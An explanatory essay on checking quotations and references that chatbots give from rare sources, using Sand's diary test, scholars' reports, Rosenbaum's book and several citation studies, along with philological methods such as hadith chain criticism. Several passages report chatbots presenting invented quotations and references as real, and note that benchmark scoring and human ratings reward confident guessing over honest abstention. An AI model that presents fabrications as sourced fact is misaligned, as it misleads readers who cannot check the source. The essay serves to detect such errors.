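# Verifying AI-supplied quotations where few experts can check them

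## Why invented quotations get past almost every reader

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, generates text by predicting which words are likely to come next. People now ask these programs what old books, letters and inscriptions contain, and the answers often include quotations. Some of these are fabricated, meaning that the supposed source does not contain the quoted words. If that source is Shakespeare, a search engine or any of his many readers can expose the fabrication. But only a handful of people can do so for a Sanskrit play, a Syriac homily or an unpublished diary, and a typical quotation of 10 to 50 words gives even them little to go on. Philologists, who establish the wording of old texts and trace how they were passed down, have exposed forged and altered texts for centuries. It is still unclear how much of their method applies to a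 machine that can produce fabricated quotations by the thousand.

Jordan Sand (2026), in *AI Is an Anti-Primary Source Machine*, describes a small test on a text of this kind. Sand teaches Japanese history at Georgetown University and assigns students one paragraph from the diary of Setsuko S., a sixteen-year-old schoolgirl writing in August 1944, more than a month after the Battle of Saipan ended. Her family printed the diary privately in Japanese in 2019. It is not online, and the English version of the paragraph is Sand's own. In spring 2026, a puzzling misquotation in a student paper made Sand wonder whether a language model had somehow acquired that translation. Sand asked three chatbots what Setsuko S. said in her diary about Saipan.

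ChatGPT returned several lines of direct quotation, all false. Gemini Pro returned an invented summary in which Setsuko worked as a typist on Saipan, watched American ships fill the horizon and went from pride and duty to disillusionment. DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, correctly answered that no widely known public record of the diary existed. The real Setsuko spent the war in the Shizuoka countryside and never visited Saipan. Her entry responds to a newspaper story about the civilians who killed themselves there, and it ends with the wish to be no weaker than the women who had died. Gemini's summary therefore also reversed the sentiment of the source. When Sand asked for more detail and for references, ChatGPT and Gemini Pro elaborated on their first answers.

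Sand hesitates to generalise about the three systems from one question to each, but the answers are better evidence about readers. Sand could see the error because Sand owned the book, read the language and had translated that paragraph. A student given the same answer would have seen a name, a battle and some moving sentences, all in keeping with nearly everything in English that connects Japan with Saipan.

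Sanskritists had already discussed this problem on the INDOLOGY mailing list for scholars of South Asia. In a message of 21 September titled *AI hallucinations*, Csaba Dezső (2025) reported trying to use ChatGPT to research critiques of heaven in literature. The general answers looked promising, but most of the precise references were hallucinations, and some of the Sanskrit quotations were also invented. Dezső's question had mistakenly named Īśvarakṛṣṇa instead of Īśvaradatta. ChatGPT's answer didn't correct the mistake. Claude's did, but it also included fabrications, which is arguably worse because such a correction would lead a reader to trust the next sentence.

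An AI search summary translated *Dhvanyāloka*, the title of a classic of Sanskrit poetics, correctly as "light of suggestion" but also as "world of implied meanings", confusing *āloka* (light) with *loka* (world). In the thread *AI hallucinations*, Aleksandar Uskokov (2025) asked how long such an error would take to appear in a publication. Madhav Deshpande, an emeritus professor of Sanskrit, asked chatbots about Pāṇini, the ancient grammarian whose rules scholars cite by number, and received irrelevant rules under wrong numbers. Antonia Ruppel wrote that someone who does not already know the answer cannot tell whether a reply is right or merely sounds right.

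Lorna Waddington (2026) reached the same view in *The Presence of Absence*, writing about the history of Nazi Germany, a field with many more experts: "The failures are visible only to the people who least need the tool." Waddington asked ChatGPT about *Der Giftpilz*, an antisemitic children's book of 1938. The first answer gave the publisher, Julius Streicher, as the author. The same session then produced a reference to the book in Goebbels's diary, which Waddington checked and found genuine. In a later session, ChatGPT's answer was that Goebbels had never mentioned the book, and in a third, its output included a neo-Nazi edition as a scholarly resource. Waddington, who uses these tools constantly and has built archival databases with them, caught every failure because the material was already familiar.

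Newer models still have this problem. In *INDRA*, Akselrad and Proctor (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 on questions about corporate archives without giving it any documents, and 65 percent of its answers contained unverifiable quotations. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the five models released this year fabricated 35.3 percent of references when they ran without web search.

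### How a model comes to quote words it never stored

Training adjusts billions of numbers inside a model so that it can predict each next word in an enormous body of text. The opening of Genesis appears in that text many thousands of times, so the model can reproduce it word for word by prediction alone. A paragraph from a rare diary appears once or never, too rarely for the model to learn its wording. But the model does learn from related material how wartime diaries begin, what people write about Saipan, and what sort of sentence follows "she wrote". When asked to quote either text, it produces one likely word after another, and readers can't tell from the answer whether it has memorised a sentence or just composed it. A chatbot with a search engine can look up sources, but only those that are online.

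Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that errors of this sort follow from the training objective even when the training text contains no errors. Their argument turns the problem of writing into a problem of judging. Divide all plausible answers into valid ones, V, and errors, E. Then set an exam in which half the items are valid answers and half are errors picked at random, and count the model as accepting an item when it assigns that item a probability above 1/|E|. The result is

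error rate in generated text ≥ 2 × (share of exam items misjudged) − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ measures how badly the model's probabilities are calibrated, a quantity that ordinary training keeps small. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with birthdays, where each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. Quotations are a harsher case. A given line of a given text has one correct wording, or a few where manuscripts differ, against an astronomical number of grammatical sentences in a suitable style, so |V|/|E| all but vanishes. If the model has nothing by which to tell the true line from its rivals, it misjudges about half the exam, and the floor under its error rate climbs towards 100 percent. Metre and stock formulas narrow the field of rivals in some genres without coming close to emptying it.

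A related result links a model's errors to how rarely facts appear in its training text. If a fifth of the birthdays in that text appear only once, a base model (one with no further tuning) should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. A lot of the Sanskrit and Syriac literature on the web is presumably there in a single transcription.

A model can imitate a style without a source for what it writes, because thousands of other texts share the style's patterns. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) describes a model of classical Chinese that explained the internet in the language of Qing-dynasty officials discussing manufacturing quotas, and Bitcoin in terms of Zhou-dynasty protocols for ritual jade. Neither passage could have had a source. In *The Illusion of Knowledge*, El Ganadi (2026) observed the same gap between style and content in images of Islamic manuscripts that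 Gemini Pro generated in March 2026. The parchment, ruling and marginal notes were convincing, and the basmala, the formula that opens nearly every chapter of the Quran, was correct or almost so. The surrounding text was a meaningless string of Arabic-looking letters, because the training data repeats the formula everywhere but not the body of a page. In written answers, the invented text is grammatical. A fabricated hadith (a report of something Muhammad said or did) can be in flawless Arabic, and as El Ganadi notes, a non-expert then sees no surface sign that anything is wrong.

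Rare texts are especially prone to invented quotations because the model lacks their words and has plenty from similar, better-known texts. Gemini Pro gave "Now begins our cave life" as the opening of Setsuko's diary. Sand traced the phrase to the diary of an unidentified Japanese soldier, which popular accounts of the battle quote across the web. Waddington compares training data to an archive shaped by decisions about what to record, what to digitise and whose language to use, and the gaps in that archive particularly affect the fields discussed here.

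*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which models fabricated more references on less familiar topics, with rates above 80 percent for prompts about lower-income countries. For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) built 62,411 plausible names and terms for things that do not exist, and found that models respond to them much as they respond to real but rare ones. A model may therefore give much the same answer about a diary missing from its training data as about a diary nobody wrote. Models very likely do worse on quotations in Sanskrit or Coptic too, but none of this work tested them, so we can only guess how much worse.

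A model could still decline to answer, which researchers call abstention, as DeepSeek in effect did in its reply to Sand. Kalai and colleagues attribute the rarity of abstention to the tests developers use to compare models. Most of these give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a one percent chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. The wording of the question also matters. Jung and Gonen found that six mid-sized open models invented content in 16.2 percent of cases when asked whether a thing existed, and in 33.4 percent when asked what it meant. Sand's question presupposed that the model had access to what Setsuko wrote, as most requests for a quotation do.

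### The kinds of error, and the philologist's terms

Quotations go wrong in several ways, and a check that catches one kind can miss another entirely.

- Invented words. ChatGPT's lines from Setsuko's diary are an example: nobody wrote them.
- Altered words. Steven Rosenbaum's book *The Future of Truth*, which Rosenbaum researched and edited with the help of ChatGPT and Claude, quotes the philosopher Lee McIntyre on attempts to undermine truth. The phrase "a form of ideological supremacy" is McIntyre's. The rest of the quotation, about displacing truth "as a societal value", is not his wording, as he told the New York Times in a report carried by the Miami Herald as *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up by AI* (2026).
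- Wrong author or passage. Gemini credited a passage of *Mein Kampf* to the British strategist Liddell Hart, dated it to 1932 and supplied Waddington with a historical context to match.
- Real words cut so as to change their sense. The old classroom illustration is Psalm 14, which does contain the words "There is no God", directly after "The fool hath said in his heart".
- A translation passed off as an original. Saying 97 of the Gospel of Thomas survives only in Coptic, although scholars generally think the work was first written in Greek. A model that prints a Greek text of the saying has translated the Coptic backwards, or translated an English version of it, and has presented the result as the ancient wording.

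The invented and altered quotations are fabricated, and so is the Greek of saying 97. The *Mein Kampf* passage is misattributed, which means the words are real but credited to the wrong author, work or passage. Checking only whether the words exist somewhere won't catch this kind of error. The clipped psalm is neither fabricated nor misattributed, since the words and the reference are both correct. To find the problem, a reader has to look at the sentence before it.

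In philology, a witness is a manuscript, early translation or ancient citation that preserves all or part of a text. The Coptic Thomas, for example, is a witness to a lost Greek work. A critical edition is a printed text that an editor compiles by comparing witnesses, with notes recording where they differ. Those notes are especially important for checking a quotation that seems altered, because a line that differs from the printed text may match a manuscript the editor chose not to follow. A mismatch therefore does not by itself prove that a model changed anything.

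A forgery is a whole text made to pass as the work of another author or period, such as the Donation of Constantine, a medieval document in the name of a fourth-century emperor. An interpolation consists of words added to a genuine text after its author finished it. The standard example is the sentence about the Trinity in the First Letter of John, which is missing from the early Greek manuscripts. In both cases, somebody wrote the words down and others copied them, so scholars can investigate who wrote them and when. Usually somebody also stood to gain, which is another clue. A fabricated quotation closely fits the question that prompted it, but it has no source earlier than the chatbot's answer and no forger with a motive.

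Islamic scholarship dealt with sayings that circulate without a source by attaching a record of transmission to the text. A hadith carries an *isnād*, the chain of named narrators who passed it down, and its authority rests on that chain. El Ganadi lists fabricated chains among the recurring failures of language models on classical commentary, so a model can invent the chain as well as the saying.

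### When the people quoted are alive to object

Rosenbaum's book shows that such errors can survive even under far better conditions. It came out in May 2026 with more than 400 citations, after five editorial rounds and over 4,000 tracked changes. Five days later a New York Times reporter asked for the source of one quotation, which the book credited to an anonymous researcher at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The newspaper then contacted the people quoted. The technology journalist Kara Swisher replied that she "never said that". Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist, said that two quotations attributed to her book were not in it and were also bad science, because she would never describe emotions as reactions to the truth. Meredith Broussard recognised her own words but said they came from a 2023 radio interview, not from her *Artificial Unintelligence*, which the book had cited.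 The story ran two days after the reporter's call. In *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, Rosenbaum (2026) gives a final count of 26 quotations that did not hold up.

In a similar account in the Columbia Journalism Review, a writer described finding a remark attributed to them that they didn't recognize. The remark appeared in a post by Vandermeersch, a fellow at the publisher Mediahuis, along with invented remarks credited to seven other people. Fifteen of Vandermeersch's 53 posts contained fabricated quotations.

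A living author is an excellent person to check a quotation with, because they know both the words and the thinking behind them, and asking takes one message. McIntyre's case suggests how subtle an error an author can catch. He found all the ideas compatible with his work, and only the phrase "societal value" looked wrong to him, a problem an editor could not have spotted.

Rosenbaum recalls that the early hallucinations were easy to spot before publication, with dead links, false document numbers or quotations that had no source, and that those which "read cleanly" got through. He also believes that AI tools "fixed" some genuine quotations during editing, although he is reconstructing events in which he has a stake. His first point is more persuasive, because editors remove whatever looks wrong, so the fabrications left in the finished book are the ones most likely to deceive its readers.

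A dead author can't be asked whether a quotation is real. One person asks the AI a question, reads the answer and decides whether to use it. Someone else, perhaps a stranger on a different continent, could see the error in a minute, but nobody sends them the answer. The reader's confidence is not a reliable substitute for that person's check. El Ganadi cites experiments by Steyvers and colleagues in which people overestimated the accuracy of model answers, and in which longer explanations raised their confidence without any gain in accuracy.

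The same gap probably affects training. Developers tune chatbots partly on human ratings of their answers, and a rater who cannot read Sanskrit cannot mark down a Sanskrit quotation for being false. If the rater likes the fluent answer, an invented quotation gets the same rating a correct one would have, and an honest refusal may well get a lower one.

On the INDOLOGY thread, Ruppel advised giving AI only work whose result is easier to check than to produce. Quotations from rare sources don't meet that standard. To confirm one line of Setsuko's diary, a reader must find the 2019 printing and read it in Japanese, and a reader who can do that could copy the line directly without using a chatbot.

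## Checking that the source exists and how its text has come down

An auditor who knows no Sanskrit or Arabic can still begin to check a quotation, because the quoted words should appear at a particular place in a text. The auditor can ask the chatbot for five details: the author, the work, the edition, the passage reference (the book, chapter, line or folio) and the wording in the original language. Each is a separate claim, and any of the first four can prove false before anyone reads the text.

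| Detail | Where to confirm it | Innocent reasons for a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Library name files, biographical dictionaries | One name has several spellings or transliterations |
| Work | Registers of a field's literature | One work has several titles |
| Edition | Library catalogues | The printing was private or very small |
| Passage reference | The numbering of that edition | Another edition numbers the text differently |
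| Original wording | The edition itself, with its notes | A manuscript differs from the printed text |

Many fields have a register of known works. The *Clavis Patrum Graecorum* numbers the works of the Greek Church Fathers and those wrongly credited to them. The *New Catalogus Catalogorum*, which the University of Madras has been compiling since the 1930s, lists Sanskrit works, authors and manuscripts.

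Asking for these details does not make the model consult a source. When Sand asked for references, ChatGPT and Gemini Pro invented more. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* reports an experiment in which ten models answered questions on the same topics with and without a request for references. The 3,030 answers written without that request contained no formal citations. A model often produces a reference only because someone asked for it, but the reference is still useful because checking it against a catalogue can reveal errors.

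The hadith "Actions are judged by intentions" shows why an auditor needs a hadith's number and the edition used, as well as the name of the collection. It came up repeatedly in *AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research* (Akbar, Hussain and colleagues, 2026), in which volunteers in Australia and Britain put everyday questions about Islam to six chatbots. The answers often named only a collection, such as that of al-Bukhari or of Muslim ibn al-Hajjaj, both ninth-century scholars. In al-Bukhari's collection this hadith is number 1. In Muslim's it is number 1907 in one widely used numbering and 4692 in an older English one. An auditor who opens the wrong edition will find a different saying at that number and may mark a correct citation as an error.

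Akbar and colleagues rated missing hadith numbers "common", bare mentions of a collection "frequent" and possible invented citations "rare", but they gave no counts and based these ratings on half of the fifty questions. The "rare" group consists of references that looked authentic but lacked the detail needed to trace them, so nobody showed that they were false. Still, the pattern is believable for questions about honesty, charity and fasting, because famous sayings on these topics appear thousands of times in a model's training data. A vague reference on these topics usually accompanies real words. That assumption is unsafe for a Syriac homily, where a vague reference only means that the auditor has nothing to look up yet. A precise reference is no better evidence until someone looks it up, since a model can generate a chapter number as easily as a name.

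A refusal can also be misread as a sign that a source doesn't exist. DeepSeek declined to describe Setsuko's diary, which does exist. A model that often refuses may still fabricate when it does answer. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Claude Opus 4.8 declined 52.1 percent of requests for a reference, far more than any other model, and 21.3 percent of its remaining answers were fabricated.

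### Authorities that nobody else mentions

Historians of Rome have long dealt with invented references in the *Historia Augusta*, a Latin collection of thirty biographies of emperors, heirs and usurpers from 117 to 284. Six named authors supposedly wrote it under Diocletian and Constantine, around 300. It is full of letters, speeches and decrees, and it cites its sources far more often than most ancient histories. Edward Gibbon relied on it heavily, and for much of the third century there is no other long account in Latin.

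In 1889, Hermann Dessau concluded that one person had written the whole collection late in the fourth century. According to Syme (1980) in *Controversy abating and credulity curbed?*, Dessau was writing entries for a biographical register of the Roman Empire when he came upon people with names such as Toxotius and Nicomachus, which belonged to aristocrats of a much later period. He also found that the life of Septimius Severus reproduces a passage of Aurelius Victor, a historian who wrote in 360. Rohrbacher (2013), in *The Sources of the Historia Augusta Re-examined*, points out that the life even repeats Victor's mistake of merging a short-lived emperor with a jurist of similar name.

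Once scholars suspected the work, they looked up its authorities. Rohrbacher counts thirty-five that are otherwise unknown. The author mentions one of them, the biographer Junius Cordus, twenty-seven times, mostly to scold him for triviality. Twice the author calls him Aelius Cordus, which Syme takes to mean that the author forgot what he had called him. Syme also counts more than two hundred bogus people. In the life of the emperor Tacitus, which fills fifteen modern pages, the only genuine names are those of emperors.

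The convenience of the documents showed that they were invented. In the life of Aurelian, the prefect of Rome laments to the biographer that no life of that emperor exists, then offers him the emperor's own memoirs. Invention also increases where the real sources run out. Most of the text after Caracalla, who died in 217, is invented, and by one estimate that Syme reports, only about 2 percent of the life of Severus Alexander is factual. The same odd words and phrases recur in lives credited to different authors, and in letters and speeches supposedly written by many people over more than a century.

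Dessau did not persuade everyone. Theodor Mommsen, the historian of Rome, replied with a theory of later editing, and well into the twentieth century Arnaldo Momigliano was still asking who could have gained from so elaborate a fraud. Rohrbacher answers that the work is a literary game for readers who would catch its allusions. The review *A Revised Loeb of Historia Augusta* treats it as the consensus that the six authors are fictitious. The question of motive kept the dispute alive for decades, but someone auditing a chatbot does not need to answer it.

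A name that appears in only one source is suspect, but that doesn't prove it was invented. Scholars thought the *Historia Augusta* had invented Veturius Macrinus until an inscription showed that he had commanded the imperial guard in 193. The same work cites Acholius four times, and most scholars dismiss him as invented, but Estrada San Juan argues in *History and Fantasy on Acholius, the Biographer* that the name conceals a real writer. In Coptic or Syriac, where much of the literature is lost, many real authors must be mentioned only once in the texts that survive.

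Little of this carries over to one quotation of 25 words. The auditor can't infer anything from how conveniently it fits the question, since a real line that a search engine chose for relevance would fit just as well. The passage is also too short to show habits of style. A program can still look up the name of the source. Classicists had hundreds of inventions by one author to compare, and an auditor can build a similar sample by asking one model for a hundred passages from the same field and counting the cited authorities that no register lists. The count indicates how far to trust the model in that field, but not whether a particular quotation is real.

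### Footnotes that nobody followed

The Zhemao hoaxes on Chinese Wikipedia show how long invented references can last when readers cannot easily open the sources. Under the name Zhemao and at least three others, a woman wrote 206 articles on Russian history and contributed to hundreds more over about ten years, according to Sixth Tone's *She Spent a Decade Writing Fake Russian History. Wikipedia Just Noticed*. In her largest creation, Tver and Moscow fought for nearly two centuries over a silver mine at Kashin, where 30,000 slaves and 10,000 freedmen worked. Kashin is a real town and the two states were rivals, but there was no mine. Zhemao presented herself as a diplomat's daughter with a degree in Russian history. She later wrote that she was a housewife with a high-school education, and that she had invented most of the articles to fill gaps left by the first few.

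Yifan, a fantasy novelist, exposed her in 2022 while looking for material. He noticed that the Russian versions of these articles were shorter than the Chinese ones or missing. A footnote on medieval mining led to a paper on automated mining in the twenty-first century. Slashdot's *A Bored Chinese Housewife Spent Years Falsifying Russian History On Wikipedia*, which reproduces part of a VICE report, adds that he asked Russian speakers about the mine and found that the pages or editions she cited did not exist.

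None of these checks took a specialist, and a program could have done some of them. Software can easily compare the length of articles across languages, and it can detect that a paper's title has nothing to do with the sentence it supports, but nobody had a reason to try. In 2013, when Zhemao was already at work, an opinion piece in Wikipedia's own newspaper, The Signpost, warned that editors soon remove claims with no reference but rarely check the references that are given, least of all those to offline sources that do not exist.

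Sixth Tone's reporters also made a mistake in this case. They first spelled the town "Kashen", from the Chinese form of its name, and assumed that it was as fictional as the mine. They later learned from a Russian news site that the town was real. An automatic search for a Sanskrit or Syriac author can go wrong in the same way, so it has to try every common transliteration before it reports that the author did not exist.

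### Where the words entered the text

Even when the source exists and the reference is right, the words may not be the author's. In the King James Bible, the fifth chapter of the First Letter of John names three witnesses in heaven, "the Father, the Word, and the Holy Ghost", and says that "these three are one". Scholars call this later addition to the text the Comma Johanneum, because "comma" once meant a short clause.

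Several hundred Greek manuscripts contain 1 John, but only about ten have the Comma. In several of those it is a later note in the margin, and the oldest manuscript with the words in the text itself dates from around the fourteenth century. The early Syriac and Coptic translations lack it, as do the oldest manuscripts of the Latin Vulgate. Greek theologians argued about the Trinity throughout the fourth century without quoting the verse that would have helped most. The first clear quotation is in Latin, from late fourth-century Spain. Erasmus left the words out of his first two printed editions of the Greek New Testament. He added them to the third, in 1522, after a Greek manuscript containing them turned up, probably copied only a year or two earlier. Later editions kept the words, and the King James translators worked from those editions. Most scholars think the words began as a Latin reader's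 comment in the margin and were later copied into the text.

A chatbot that quotes the Comma from the King James Bible has therefore quoted accurately. But the words are an interpolation, and anyone who uses them as evidence of what the letter's author believed will be wrong, so the auditor asks for an edition. A modern critical edition settles the point in a single note. Because that note depends on which witnesses contain the words, a passage of 25 words is as easy to judge as a whole chapter. This method requires witnesses to compare, and many Coptic sermons survive only in a single damaged codex, where an old interpolation may be impossible to detect. A fabricated quotation from such a sermon is easier to detect, provided that somebody can read the codex and the relevant page survives.

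### What hadith critics do with a chain

A hadith's *isnād*, or chain of narrators, shows how it was transmitted. From the eighth century onwards, Muslim critics developed a procedure for testing these chains.

1. Identify each person in the chain, using the large biographical dictionaries that scholars compiled for this purpose.
2. Check that each narrator could have heard the saying from the one before, given their dates and where they lived.
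3. Look up what earlier critics thought of each narrator's honesty and memory.
4. Collect the other chains for the same saying. A narrator who keeps reporting what no fellow student heard from the same teacher loses credit.
5. Look for hidden defects, such as a weak teacher whom someone has quietly dropped, or a remark by one of Muhammad's companions that has become a saying of Muhammad himself.

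The saying about intentions passes this check. Al-Bukhari heard it from al-Humaydi, who got it from Sufyan ibn Uyayna, who got it from Yahya ibn Said. Yahya got it from Muhammad ibn Ibrahim, who got it from Alqama ibn Waqqas, who heard it from the caliph Umar. Medieval critics thought well of all these narrators. They also noticed that only one accepted line of narrators runs from the Prophet Muhammad to Yahya, after whom dozens of people transmit the saying. The Prophet died in 632 and Yahya in about 760, so the saying depends on that one line for more than a century.

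Modern historians disagree about how much such a thread is worth as evidence. Joseph Schacht argued in 1950 that chains tended to grow backwards, with jurists crediting a rule first to a recent teacher, then to one of Muhammad's companions and finally to Muhammad, so that the most complete chains are often the latest. Where many chains meet in one person, Schacht suspected that this person, or someone using his name, had put the saying into circulation. On that view, the chains for the saying about intentions trace it back only to Yahya.

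Michael Cook raised a problem for both sides. A student who learned a saying from a classmate could look better taught by crediting the classmate's teacher directly. This created a second chain that seemed independent of the first. If students did this often, the point where chains meet may simply result from these false credits. The dating method performed badly when Cook tested it on prophecies of the end of the world, which historians can date separately by finding where their accurate "predictions" stop.

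Harald Motzki defended the early material using a collection from the early ninth century. A leading informant in it relies on one teacher for many reports and on others for few, and sometimes admits to being unsure what he heard. Motzki thought a forger would have been neater and would have credited more of the reports to the most respected authorities. He also checked whether the wording of a hadith varies along with its chains of transmission, as it should if people really passed it on.

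On balance, a chain is weak evidence by itself but good evidence when independent records constrain it. Al-Bukhari's narrators appear in thousands of other chains and have entries in dictionaries by other writers. A chatbot can list famous narrators in a plausible order, but such chains are among the easier inventions to catch because so much of the Arabic literature on narrators is now digital. A program can check whether each pair of neighbours occurs in any recorded chain, and a specialist should look at any pair that doesn't.

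### What could serve as a chain for a chatbot's answer

No narrators passed down a chatbot's answer, and the reference it gives comes from the same process that produced the quotation. Evidence of the quotation's origin therefore has to come from outside the answer.

When a chatbot searches the web, the software around the model can log the query, the pages it fetched and the text it passed to the model. An auditor can use that log to compare the quotation with its supposed source. Some systems make this comparison unnecessary by copying the passage from a database without involving the model. The log only traces the answer to a web page, so someone still has to find out which edition the page copied. Users generally see only a list of links, which can vary for the same question. Akbar and colleagues describe a question about faith that was entered on two phones. One phone showed recognised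 educational sites and hadith collections, while the other showed a mixture that included social media and discussion forums. An auditor who wants the log must have it saved when the answer is generated.

When a model answers from memory, the closest thing to a chain of transmission is its training text. In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, released OLMoTrace, a tool that searches the full training text of the institute's OLMo models, trillions of words, for exact matches with parts of an answer. It selects the longest and most distinctive matches and shows the documents that contain them, usually within seconds. A match gives the auditor a document to examine, but it does not prove that the model took the words from that document, which may itself misquote its source.

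A failure to match could be even more informative, because the training text is a complete record of what the model learned from, while no library catalogue or digital corpus covers everything ancient authors wrote. Suppose that a model without web access prints 25 words of Sanskrit and no long stretch of them occurs anywhere in its training text, under any common transliteration. Then the model composed them, and the chance that they match a real author's sentence is negligible unless the line consists of stock formulas. The test does not work on translations, because the English wording may be new even when the Sanskrit behind it is real, which is another reason to demand the original. The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do not publish their training text, so only they could offer the check. It would help scholars of rare texts more than most of what outsiders can build.

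Agreement between models resembles a set of parallel chains, and Cook's objection applies to it, since the models learned from much of the same web and a false line on a popular site can reach them all. Agreement and repetition are still useful filters for modern research papers. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* reports that works cited by at least three models were real 95.6 percent of the time, and works that the same model repeated in at least two runs were real 88.9 percent of the time. But these figures measure whether a work exists, which is much easier to establish than its wording. Three models will also seldom name the same obscure homily, so requiring agreement would reject many real rare sources along with the invented ones.

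### How often the references are invented

Scientific references are easier to audit than quotations from old texts because large databases list most published papers. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* used passages from 69 published papers, each with one reference removed, and asked 26 models to supply it. A program searched for every title in four indexes, and people then reviewed the candidate matches. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4 percent were fabricated, 30.9 percent named a real paper with a working identifier, 12.0 percent named a real paper without one, and 1.7 percent were refusals. When the paper was real and the identifier worked, the author list was correct only about half the time, typically because the model gave the correct first author and made up the rest. One response paired the exact title of a heart study with the identifier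 of an orthodontics paper. A program that checks only whether the title exists or only whether the identifier works would accept this reference.

Fifty of the 69 passages were published with a reference already known to be false. The models rarely reproduced these old fakes and generally made up new ones, so a blacklist of known fakes would catch very little.

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* covers 69,557 references generated by ten models in engineering, climate science, biomedicine and computing. A program searched for them in three databases and classed between 11.4 and 56.8 percent as fabricated, depending on the model. A second check, by a model with web search, found that 8 of 75 references classed as fabricated were real, an error rate of roughly one in ten even in fields with excellent databases.

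In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked instead for invented references that authors had let through. They checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers and PubMed Central, an archive of medical journals. Because typing errors and gaps in the databases always leave some real references unmatched, they measured the failure rate before chatbots were in wide use and counted only the later excess. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39 percent of references on arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing), 0.21 percent on bioRxiv (biology), 0.27 percent in PubMed Central, and 1.91 percent on SSRN (social sciences, law and the humanities). Assuming the trend held to the end of the year, they estimate 146,932 invented references for 2025 in these four collections alone.

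These rates are far below those of the laboratory tests, but the denominators differ, since most references in print never came from a chatbot. Editors leave most of the false ones in. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references into journals and found that 85.3 percent of the invented references survived publication. The invented references were also scattered thinly over many papers, so an editor cannot catch most of them by rejecting a few obviously bad manuscripts.

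The baseline method would be hard to repeat for quotations from rare sources because it needs databases that contain nearly everything. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, the first search alone matched 95.1 percent of references. Before the later searches, they used a language model to remove entries that did not look like academic publications. That step would presumably have removed a citation of a palm-leaf manuscript or a box of letters, so it would have been counted as neither real nor invented. Nobody has a comparable figure for invented references to manuscripts and archives.

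### Requests for records that never existed

Librarians and archivists are receiving requests for these invented sources. In December 2025, Vergano's *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals* reported the Library of Virginia's estimate that ChatGPT had generated 15 percent of the reference questions it received by email. Some cited published works that do not exist, and others cited one-of-a-kind documents. Sarah Falls of the library told Vergano that her staff find it much harder to disprove the existence of a one-of-a-kind document. WKAR's *Michigan librarians say they're being asked to find non-existent references* (2026) describes a similar rise in such requests in Michigan.

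The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), whose archives historians of war use heavily, has had to warn readers in its *Important notice* that chatbots invent catalogue numbers, descriptions of documents and even whole platforms. The notice adds that chatbots cannot indicate that no information exists, which is too strong, since Claude Opus 4.8 declined half of the requests for references it was given. More helpfully, it explains that a search may also fail because the citation is incomplete or another institution holds the document. The ICRC also tells readers that a failed search does not mean it is hiding something, so some of them evidently trust the chatbot over the archive.

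Falls's difficulty comes from the way archives describe their holdings. A library catalogue lists each book, but an archive's inventory usually lists only boxes or folders, and a folder labelled "Correspondence, 1944" may hold two hundred letters that nobody has listed. A program can establish that an archive has no such series or that the box number is too high, but if the box exists, someone has to open it to check whether the document is there.

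For printed and well-numbered texts, a program can do most of the initial checking. It can search library catalogues for the author and the work, and reject impossible references without seeing the text. Pāṇini's grammar has eight books of four chapters each, so rule 5.6.12 cannot exist, and neither can saying 120 of the Gospel of Thomas, which has 114. The wrong rule numbers that Deshpande received may well have been within range, in which case a program would need the text itself to detect the error. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* also describes a classifier that judges a reference from the text of the reference alone. Given one fabricated and one real reference from a model whose output it had not been trained on, it ranked the fabricated one as more suspicious about 83 percent of the time. That is accurate enough for deciding which references to check first, at least for modern papers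 like those it was trained on.

Manuscripts are harder to check. The works of Shenoute, the most important author in Coptic, survive mainly in codices from the White Monastery in Upper Egypt, whose leaves are now scattered among libraries in many countries. Specialists cite them by a two-letter code for the original codex and a page number. To find that page, an auditor has to consult Stephen Emmel's two-volume reconstruction of the codices (2004) and then the library that owns the leaf. Many Indian collections have only a handwritten list of their manuscripts, or none. If a program can't find a manuscript cited from one of these collections, it should report that it found nothing, not that the source is false.

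The Library of Virginia plans to ask people to vet their sources before they write, to disclose when a reference came from AI, and to accept a limit on the time staff spend verifying it. Archives could reasonably also run the automatic checks on each request as it arrives. These would catch a missing series or an impossible box number without taking the archivist's time, leaving more of it for references that can only be checked by opening a box.

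## Searching digitised texts for the quoted words

If someone has digitised a source, a program can search its text for the quoted words. An exact search can miss a genuine quotation, because a single difference in spelling, punctuation or word spacing makes it fail. Better methods come from text reuse detection, the computer search for passages that repeat or rework earlier ones. Scholars developed it to find out what older authors had read, since a Church Father who borrowed half a line of Virgil often didn't say so. Editors used to spot such borrowings from memory and list them in their notes. *Quantitative Intertextuality from the Digital Humanities Perspective* (Duan, 2025) surveys the computer methods that now do much of this work. In 2018 a study of classical Chinese texts found about 200,000 pairs of related passages, and by 2024 another had found 14 million.

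Checking a chatbot's quotation takes far less computing than a study of textual borrowing, which compares every passage in one collection with every passage in another. An auditor has one quotation and usually the name of its source. The program builds an index once, listing every place where each word occurs, and can then search millions of words in a fraction of a second, so it could easily handle thousands of quotations a day. Most of the effort goes into giving the same word the same form in the quotation and in the corpus.

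### A line of Virgil, step by step

In the second book of the *Aeneid*, Aeneas describes meeting his wife's ghost during the fall of Troy: *obstipui, steteruntque comae et uox faucibus haesit*. He was dumbstruck, his hair stood up and his voice stuck in his throat. Suppose a chatbot gives the line as *Obstupui, steterunt comae, et vox faucibus haesit*. At seven words, the line is a harder test than most of the quotations at issue.

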